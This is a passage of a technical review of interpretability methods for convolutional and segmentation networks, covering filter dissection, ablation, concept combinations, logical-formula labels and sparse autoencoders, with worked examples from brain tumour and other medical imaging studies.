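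The two studies are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. A loss of 50 points in one class lowers the average by only 50/365, or 0.14 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel that. A researcher could miss a similar loss in a tumour network by recording only the share of correctly labelled voxels, which hardly changes when a region as small as necrosis is lost. The procedure above therefore records Dice for each region.

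Judging a filter by its worst-hit class can also mislead, because the largest of 365 changes in class accuracy will be sizeable even if the changes are random. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class. If removing a filter flipped 10 answers in each class, with gains and losses equally likely, the worst class would typically lose about 5 points by luck. A loss of 23 or 50 points is far beyond that, but the average worst-class loss is closer to it, at around 8% according to Freiesleben. Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of filters, which are equally likely to look important by luck. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing single filters did.

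#### Removing groups of filters

Removing several filters together has larger effects. Bau and colleagues (2020) ranked the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts. They ranked the filters on training images, then used new images to measure the effect of removing groups of them. The middle column gives the accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would give 50%.

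| Filters removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 scene classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the four most important filters for the ski resort class lowered its accuracy to 64.0%. Those filters were labelled snow, mountains, houses and trees, which makes sense for a ski resort. Removing the 20 most important filters for each class lowered accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%.

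This is strong evidence that a few filters account for most of this layer's contribution to recognising a given scene. It is weaker evidence about labels, because Bau and colleagues chose the filters by how much removing them hurt recognition and looked at the labels afterwards. Someone who dissects a tumour network starts with a label and wants to know whether it predicts how much removing the filter will hurt the segmentation.

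Studies that start from the labels give mixed results. In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu removed 27 units of AlexNet that they had matched to six kinds of clothing. Accuracy fell most for the class "clothing store", as expected, but only by 8 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues lowered a class's accuracy by more than 40 points on average by removing the 10 filters whose removal hurt it most. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Massidda and Bacciu counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.

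Zhou and colleagues also tested how well concept scores predict a filter's role. They trained a simple program on the filters of three networks to predict, from a filter's IoU with each of 1,198 concepts, which scene class would be hurt most by removing the filter. On two other networks it was right 38.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. Overlap with concepts therefore helps predict a filter's function, though the program was wrong for most filters. It also used all of a filter's scores, whereas a dissection label keeps only the highest.

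Networks that generate pictures are the closest parallel to segmentation, because researchers can count the pixels that change. Bau and colleagues picked the 20 filters with the highest IoU for "tree" in a network that draws outdoor scenes with churches. Removing these filters cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures and left the buildings intact. The labels clearly predicted the effect, but other filters must also contribute to drawing trees, since nearly half of the tree pixels remained.

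*GAN Dissection* (2018) also ran the test in reverse, forcing 20 "door" filters to high values instead of switching filters off. Doors appeared readily on buildings but almost never in the sky or on trees. The paper combines the two tests into one measure, the average difference in how much of the concept appears with the filters forced on and forced off. In a tumour network, a researcher could raise an "edema" filter in a patch of healthy white matter and see whether the edema mask spreads there. Because the effect may depend on location, as it did with the doors, the researcher would need to try several places before concluding that a filter has no effect.

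#### Training networks to do without selective filters

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a filter, but not whether the network needed to learn such a filter. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied the second question by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity for single classes.

Penalising selectivity did surprisingly little harm to accuracy. In one network, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. The researchers also checked that the networks weren't simply moving the selectivity into mixtures of filters.

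This is consistent with the bedroom and ski resort results, because a network that has learned a bed filter may depend on it even if a differently trained network could recognise bedrooms without one. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selective filters matter for learning mainly in the first few passes through the training data.

The experiment weakens any argument that a good tumour segmentation network must contain an edema detector. But Leavitt and Morcos tested only classifiers, and a filter's selectivity for a class differs from its overlap with a region.

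### Few tests in medical segmentation

Ablations of labelled filters in medical segmentation networks are still very rare, and none of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here carries out the full procedure described above.

Some recent work comes close to testing whether a labelled filter affects the segmentation. Ahmed and colleagues change features built from combinations of filters in brain tumour networks and measure the effect on Dice. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) switches off the features most associated with a concept, or keeps only those, but in a network that classifies mammograms rather than segmenting them. *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2026) tests segmentation networks by altering patches of the image, so it shows which parts of a scan matter but doesn't identify the filters that do.

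*Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* intervenes inside segmentation networks, but on all their features at once. In one convolutional network, the intervention reduced Dice on polyps from 0.960 to 0. This drop shows that the intervention broke the network, but not what any particular filter does.

In *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) labelled features in networks that segment prostate and pancreatic cancer. They required an IoU of at least 0.5, far above 0.04, and two radiologists independently agreed with every label they were shown. In their examples, a "tumor" feature was strongly active when the segmentation succeeded and almost inactive when it failed.

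That is good evidence for Freiesleben's first condition but not for the second. A faint tumour could both weaken the feature and spoil the mask, without the weakened feature causing the bad mask. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures "concept occurrence rather than causal relationships". A direct test of the second condition would be to switch the feature off on scans the network segments correctly and check whether the tumour disappears from the mask.

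Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. Testing every filter in a layer of 64 on the 48 held-out scans that Natekar and colleagues used would take 65 × 48 = 3,120 runs, including those of the unchanged network. At ten seconds per run, that is less than nine hours on one computer.

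## Labelling combinations of filters and sparse features

Dissecting or ablating a single filter assumes that one filter is the right unit to label. The rotation test showed that single filters match concepts better than random mixtures of filters do, but one filter can still respond to several concepts, and one concept can involve many filters. A hypothetical layer with two filters illustrates both problems.

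| Tissue | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edema | 8 | 0 |
| Bright caps at the ventricles | 8 | 8 |
| Blood vessels | 0 | 8 |
| Other healthy tissue | 0 | 0 |

Filter 1 responds equally to edema and to the caps, so "edema" describes only part of what it does. No filter responds to the caps alone. But each tissue produces a different pair of responses, so the two filters together can distinguish all four tissues.

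*Net2Vec* gives a reason to expect such sharing: a layer usually has far fewer filters than a complex scene has concepts. This argument is weaker for a tumour network, which marks only a few regions, though the network may also need to recognise vessels and caps to exclude them.

### Learning a weight for each filter

Network dissection starts with a filter and looks for a concept. *Net2Vec* starts with a concept and looks for a combination of filters. It applies the usual 0.5% threshold to every filter, then learns one weight per filter and calculates, at each pixel,

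*M* = σ(*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …)

where *m*ₖ is 1 if filter *k* is active there and 0 if it isn't, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The pixel joins the mask if *M* is above 0.5, which happens when the total is above zero. In the example, weights of 1 and −2 give totals of 1 for edema, −1 for the caps, −2 for vessels and 0 for other tissue, so the mask contains only edema. The weights come from training on the concept's masks, while the network itself stays fixed.

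The researchers compared a combination of filters with the best single filter for each of 682 Broden concepts, using held-out images. The combination did at least as well for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 75.7% in its fifth. On average, combinations scored two to four times as high as single filters in networks trained with labels, and five to six times as high in networks trained without them. The best results came from using about 16 filters for objects, 8 for parts and materials, and 128 for colours.

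Some of this gain probably comes from the threshold. A single filter can mark only 0.5% of all pixels, which caps its IoU with a large concept. Thirty filters that mark different places can together cover up to 15%, even if they all respond to the same thing in slightly different positions. Colours cover many pixels and needed the most filters, which fits this explanation.

There is also direct evidence that concepts share filters. About 15% of the filters in AlexNet's first layer were each the best single filter for at least 20 concepts. One filter in the fifth layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, a sensible pattern that Broden has no label for.

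*Net2Vec* trains and scores each combination only on images that contain the concept, so in brain scans, false alarms on tumour-free slices would not count. Its combinations did worse than single filters mainly on concepts that had few training images or covered less than 1% of the image on average. In the 2015 BraTS brain tumour data, each tumour region takes up less than 1% of the whole scan.

### Readable is not the same as used

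A fitted combination of filters can isolate information that the network never uses. In the two-filter example, subtracting filter 2 from filter 1 isolates edema, but the next layer may never perform that subtraction. The researcher chose the weights, so a good score shows only that some choice of weights matches the concept.

The problem is worse for implicit concepts. If four early filters copy the four MRI sequences, a weighted sum of them may outline white matter fairly well, even in a network that ignores white matter. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) count as an advantage of single-filter labels that they avoid the debate over how complex a fitted combination can be before it detects the concept itself instead of showing that the network does.

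Fitting the same kind of combination to the raw scans and to an untrained network would show how much the trained network adds. Ablating the combination would test whether the trained network uses it.

### Logical formulas for a filter

Mu and Andreas still label one filter at a time, but their longer labels join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, so filter 1 in the example could be labelled "edema OR ventricular caps". The program scores each individual concept by IoU and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of these to every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formula reaches its maximum length.

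Mu and Andreas applied this to 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. One filter that network dissection labels "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, and its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17. They also inspected 128 filters and their formulas by hand, and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

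The formulas can predict the classifier's mistakes. One filter that contributes to the prediction "swimming hole" has a formula for water that isn't blue. When the researchers coloured the water in a photograph blue, the classifier changed its prediction to "grotto". This test is better evidence of a filter's role than overlap alone, although the researchers chose the examples, and changing the picture affects other filters too.

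#### Why longer formulas score higher

La Rosa and colleagues point out that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. Suppose a filter and its label share *I* pixels and together cover *U*. Using "OR" to add a concept that doesn't overlap the old one brings in *i* pixels where the filter is active and *e* where it isn't. The score changes from *I*/*U* to (*I* + *i*)/(*U* + *e*), so it rises whenever *i*/*e* is greater than *I*/*U*.

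For a filter with an IoU of 0.05, any such concept will therefore raise the score if the filter covers more than about 5% of it. The program also has many chances to find one, because 20 concepts, three ways to join them and up to three concepts per formula give 62,720 candidates. Scoring the winning formula on new patients would show how much of the gain was due to chance.

#### "Edema and not ventricle"

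Some formulas look more specific than they are. If the edema and ventricle masks never overlap, for example, "edema AND NOT ventricle" selects the same pixels as "edema" alone. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, treat such formulas as duplicates and exclude them from their search.

AND NOT is useful when the first concept is broad. If "bright on FLAIR AND NOT ventricular caps" fits a filter clearly better than "bright on FLAIR", the filter isn't simply responding to brightness. A program can make the brightness mask by applying a cut-off, but a person has to mark the caps.

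La Rosa and Gilpin also found that the usual search misses the best formula for 10–40% of filters when concepts overlap. Nested tumour regions overlap, but a tumour study has so few concepts that a program could try every short formula.

Gurkan, Arica and Yarman Vural (2025) use a simpler approach: they drop the threshold and rank concepts for each filter by its average activation inside each concept's region. This keeps weak activations and shows when a filter responds to several concepts. But it doesn't compare the region with its surroundings, so a filter with a value of 5 everywhere gets an average of 5 for every concept.

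### How a sparse autoencoder works

Formulas describe filters that respond to a mix of concepts, but they don't separate those concepts. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them by rewriting a layer's activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at once. It learns these features without concept labels, and a researcher names them afterwards.

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns the filters' activations at one location, *x*, into feature values, *z*. The decoder then tries to rebuild *x* from *z*. In a common version, training minimises

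‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*zⱼ*|

where *x̂* is the rebuilt set of activations. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second penalises feature activity, with λ setting the balance between them. Other versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the highest feature values.

Three features are enough for the two-filter example if the encoder sets negative results to zero.

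| Feature | Encoder's calculation | Edema | Caps | Vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Filter 1 − filter 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Filter 1 + filter 2 − 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| C | Filter 2 − filter 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The decoder adds A to filter 1, C to filter 2 and B to both, which rebuilds the original values exactly. The caps could also be represented as edema plus vessels, with A and C both at 8. The penalty favours B because it is half as large for one feature at 8 as for two.

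Real layers are less tidy. Nothing guarantees that the cheapest description of the activations uses the concepts that a radiologist would choose.

### Med-SegLens

In Med-SegLens, Ahmed and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to brain scan segmentation networks of two designs, U-Net and SegFormer. SegFormer is a transformer, so its middle layers don't use ordinary convolutional filters, but like a U-Net's, they produce grids of values that an autoencoder can rewrite.

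They trained separate networks on four groups of people.

| Group | Source | Scans | What the masks mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | IXI | 576 | Brain structures |
| Adults with glioma | BraTS 2023 | 1,251 | Three tumour regions |
| Children with glioma | BraTS 2023 | 99 | Three tumour regions |
| Patients with glioma in sub-Saharan Africa | BraTS 2023 | 60 | Three tumour regions |

For each network, they trained an autoencoder on one middle layer. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features as its input has values, so a layer with 320 values at each location would yield 5,120 features. On average, 32 features are active.

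Ahmed and colleagues describe all the images as T1-weighted. If so, the networks had no FLAIR scans, on which edema is easiest to see. This could partly explain why the adult SegFormer reached a Dice of only 65% for edema, compared with 80% for enhancing tumour and 81% for the necrotic core.

#### How the features get their names

The naming program takes the images that activate a feature most and measures where the activation falls. For a region *c*, it calculates

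*p*(*c*) = activation inside *c* / total activation.

If a feature has a total activation of 1,000 on a slice and 700 of it lies in edema, *p* for edema is 0.7. The program calculates similar shares for region boundaries and for the edge of the brain. It also measures how deep in the brain the activation lies, how concentrated it is and where its centre falls. The program can then describe the feature in more detail than "edema", for example by adding the side of the brain where it activates.

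This removes the threshold, so a filter's label can no longer change from "tumour core" to "whole tumour" with it. But *p* measures only how much of the activation falls in the region, not how much of the region the feature covers, so a feature that responds to one corner of the edema can have a *p* of 1. The program also uses only the images with the strongest activations, so it can miss weaker responses to healthy tissue elsewhere, as the human raters of network dissection's labels could.

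The features of a tumour network also get their names mainly from tumour masks. The program checks the healthy network for white and grey matter, but that network was trained on brain structure masks, so these tissues are explicit concepts. Ahmed and colleagues therefore leave untested whether a tumour network learns white matter without labels.

The study does support the view that matches with tumour regions are more likely near the output. In the SegFormer for children's brain tumours, features from early layers were spread widely over the brain, while those from late layers were concentrated in the tumour.

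#### Tumour features in the two designs

On 100 adult cases, features named after tumour regions made up 2.8% of the total in the U-Net and 28.8% in SegFormer. These are shares of activation according to the main text, but shares of the active features according to a caption. Background features made up most of the total in both networks.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the U-Net relies almost entirely on background features. Their measurements don't establish this, because a feature's share of activation doesn't show how much it influences the segmentation. A U-Net's skip connections can carry tumour information around the middle layer, and the middle layers of two different designs may have different functions. In an appendix, amplifying selected U-Net features improved segmentation across age groups, so features in that layer can affect segmentation even though few of them are labelled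 as tumour.

#### Features that the groups share

Ahmed and colleagues compared the weights of two networks' autoencoders to find which features the networks shared. They paired features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the similarity was at least 0.8 in both the encoder and the decoder. The adult network shared 58.9% of its features with the children's network, 43.2% with the sub-Saharan African one and 36.1% with the healthy one.

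They attribute the low overlap with the African group partly to differences in scanners and image quality. The group's size could also matter, since 60 scans give a network much less to learn from than 1,251. Training two networks on the same patients from different starting weights would show how much overlap to expect when the population doesn't change.

They then tested what the features do by steering them, which means changing a feature's value and letting the rest of the network run as usual. Steering the features specific to the adult network strongly changed its segmentation of adult scans. Steering the features that all groups share, which mostly represent anatomy, background and boundaries, had about as little effect as steering random ones.

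This is some of the best available evidence on whether anatomical features matter for tumour segmentation, and it suggests they matter less than Natekar and colleagues hoped. But the way the features were selected partly explains the result. A feature counted as shared by all groups only if it also appeared in the healthy network, which was trained without tumours, so tumour features were unlikely to qualify. Other features may also carry the same anatomical information, in which case steering one set would change little.

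#### Raising edema Dice from 39.4% to 74.2%

The adult SegFormer marked far too much edema on children's scans. Ahmed and colleagues corrected this without retraining by adding a negative constant to the edema features. The table gives Dice for each region, in per cent, and the precision for edema, which is the share of pixels marked as edema that are correct.

| Method | Necrotic core | Edema | Enhancing tumour | Edema precision |
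|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 59.6 | 39.4 | 72.5 | 22.2 |
| Removing small patches from the output | 48.6 | 60.0 | 69.1 | 26.2 |
| Removing uncertain pixels | 59.6 | 39.6 | 73.2 | 22.4 |
| Multiplying the edema features | 58.8 | 52.3 | 71.8 | 29.1 |
| Adding a constant to the edema features | 57.5 | 74.2 | 76.1 | 73.7 |

This is much stronger evidence for the label than overlap, because the name "edema" predicted which region would change and in which direction. The other two regions changed by less than four points. No filter in the 2020 study by Natekar and colleagues has passed a test like this.

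The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. A precision of 26.2% limits Dice to 41.5% even if the network finds all the edema, yet the table lists a Dice of 60.0% in that row. The two scores probably treat slices without edema differently. If an empty mask on such a slice counts as a perfect Dice, much of the gain may come from no longer marking edema where there is none. Two baselines would be useful for comparison. One is a network that never marks edema, which would also gain this way, and the other is raising the cut-off for the edema output, which needs no autoencoder.

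Ahmed and colleagues report precision for this direction but not recall, the share of real edema that the network still detects. Recall matters because suppressing edema features could also make the network miss real edema.

Another problem is that the researchers tried steering strengths from −100 to 100 and judged them against expert masks, which a hospital wouldn't have for new patients. They say the sweep was for analysis only, and suggest choosing the strength from signs such as the network's uncertainty or the predicted lesion volume. Choosing the strength on some patients and testing it on others would give a fairer estimate of the benefit.

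Steering in the other direction helped much less. When the children's network segmented adult scans, it missed edema, and adding a constant to the edema features raised Dice only from 45.2% to 49.3%. Dice for enhancing tumour fell by five points.

#### Repairing the worst cases

Ahmed and colleagues also amplified the most active features in the 60 worst cases from each patient group. This improved 60–71% of the cases and raised average Dice on the adult cases from 25.3% to 43.0%. Most of the features that helped had background labels, so an engineer who looked only at features with tumour labels would have missed them. Amplifying these background features removed areas wrongly segmented as tumour.

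The "cases" appear to be slices, since the study elsewhere reports 2,844 adult failures among 1,251 scans. The 60 cases in each group could therefore come from far fewer than 60 patients.

### Sparse features in other medical networks

Other medical studies have mostly applied sparse autoencoders to large general-purpose image models. They offer some evidence that sparse features are cleaner than the original values, though the improvement can be small. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly each feature's correlations were spread over the findings labelled on chest X-rays. A lower score means a closer tie to one finding, and the average was 2.25 for sparse features and 2.38 for the original values.

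The researchers also had a language model name each feature from its top images, then use the name to pick out the images that activate it. The names picked out the right images more than 70% of the time for 21 sparse features, compared with two of the original values. But the autoencoder has 8,192 features, about 30% of them permanently inactive, while the original model has 512 values. If the researchers tested every active feature and every original value, the success rate was about 0.4% in both cases.

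In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI images to train sparse autoencoders on the activations of two image models and, as a control, a copy of one of them with random weights. The untrained copy's features were much less consistent in which organs they responded to. In some settings its autoencoder still rebuilt the activations about as well, so accurate rebuilding doesn't show that the features mean anything.

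A language model tried to pick the right description out of five for 100 of the most consistent features in each of the two trained models. It succeeded for 83 features in one model and 70 in the other, while guessing would get about 20. The same language model had written the descriptions, and no radiologist checked them. The scans also excluded disease, so the study can't show whether tumour features would be equally clear.

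*Mammo-SAE* compared features with boxes radiologists had drawn around masses on mammograms. Of the ten features most active on images with a mass, three had a localisation score of zero, and the best scored 0.316 out of 1. Another feature marked background and was strongly active whether or not the image showed suspicious calcifications. A feature can therefore be strongly active on images that show a concept without marking the concept.

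#### A removal test with matched controls

Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) report the most careful test of whether a medical network uses its named features in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*. They named 69 of 2,048 features after six patterns of glands and cells that pathologists had outlined. A second network takes all 2,048 features as input and assigns each part of a prostate biopsy a cancer grade of 3, 4 or 5.

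The researchers then set the named features for each grade to zero. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features that matched the named ones in number and in how often they were active.

| Grade | Change after removing the named features | Range for the 20 random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

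The numbers are changes in how much tissue the network assigned to each grade on 100 slides. The named features clearly matter, and the test is similar to the ablation procedure described for tumour networks. But half of the grade 4 markings remained, which shows that unnamed features also provide much of the evidence for that grade.

Even so, the controls could be stricter. In tumour tissue, the named features make up about 40% of the grading network's input, while random sets may contain features that are active mainly in healthy tissue. Unnamed features that are equally active in tumours would be a harder comparison. The named features also correspond to explicit concepts because Zafeiriou and colleagues adjusted the autoencoder to match the pathologists' outlines. They then trained the grading network on these features, so the result applies to a system designed to be readable rather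 than one dissected afterwards.

### Which dissection errors remain

Sparse features help most with mixed filters, because an autoencoder can separate edema and ventricular caps into different features even when the same filters respond to both. Methods that use the full range of a feature's values also avoid the fixed 0.5% threshold. Researchers can also run controls such as untrained networks and matched removals on single filters, so studies that include them deserve credit for their design more than for using an autoencoder.

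A vessel feature may still be labelled "enhancing tumour" when vessels are missing from the concept set. Replacing the masks with a language model allows more names but doesn't make them correct. Renzulli and colleagues warn that their names are sensitive to which top images they use, much as network dissection's labels depend on the probe dataset. Separating features also can't distinguish two tissues that look the same on every scan.

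Nested concepts are difficult because of the geometry of their activations. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat the activations at a location as a point in space. In a basic autoencoder, each feature is active on one side of a single flat boundary in that space. If the points for enhancing tumour lie in the middle of those for the rest of the tumour, no single boundary can separate the two groups, though several features together can. If the enhancing tumour points surround the others, even requiring several features to be active at once won't isolate them. Adding features therefore doesn't always produce one feature per tumour region.

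One concept can still involve several features. For this reason, *SCALE* (2026), a study of tissue slides, steers with whole patterns of features. *Glyph* (2026) reports that standard autoencoders tend to split broad clinical concepts into many narrow ones. If an edema feature splits into ten, ablating one of them may show almost no effect.

Autoencoders also add a source of error that single filters don't have, because the features depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points learned different features. Their own maps stayed accurate for five of the six patterns over seven training runs. Accuracy for the sixth, dead tissue inside glands, ranged from 0.72 to 0.86, where guessing gives 0.5.

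*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with baselines that have some parts fixed at random values. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained autoencoders, and the two scored about the same when the researchers edited features to change a model's output (0.73 and 0.72). A medical study should therefore include such a baseline as well as an untrained network. If steering the baseline's "edema" features fixed the children's scans equally well, little of the improvement could be attributed to the learned features.

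A feature's match with a concept also remains a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives an example from a language model, where removing the feature most associated with an answer barely changed the answer's probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.
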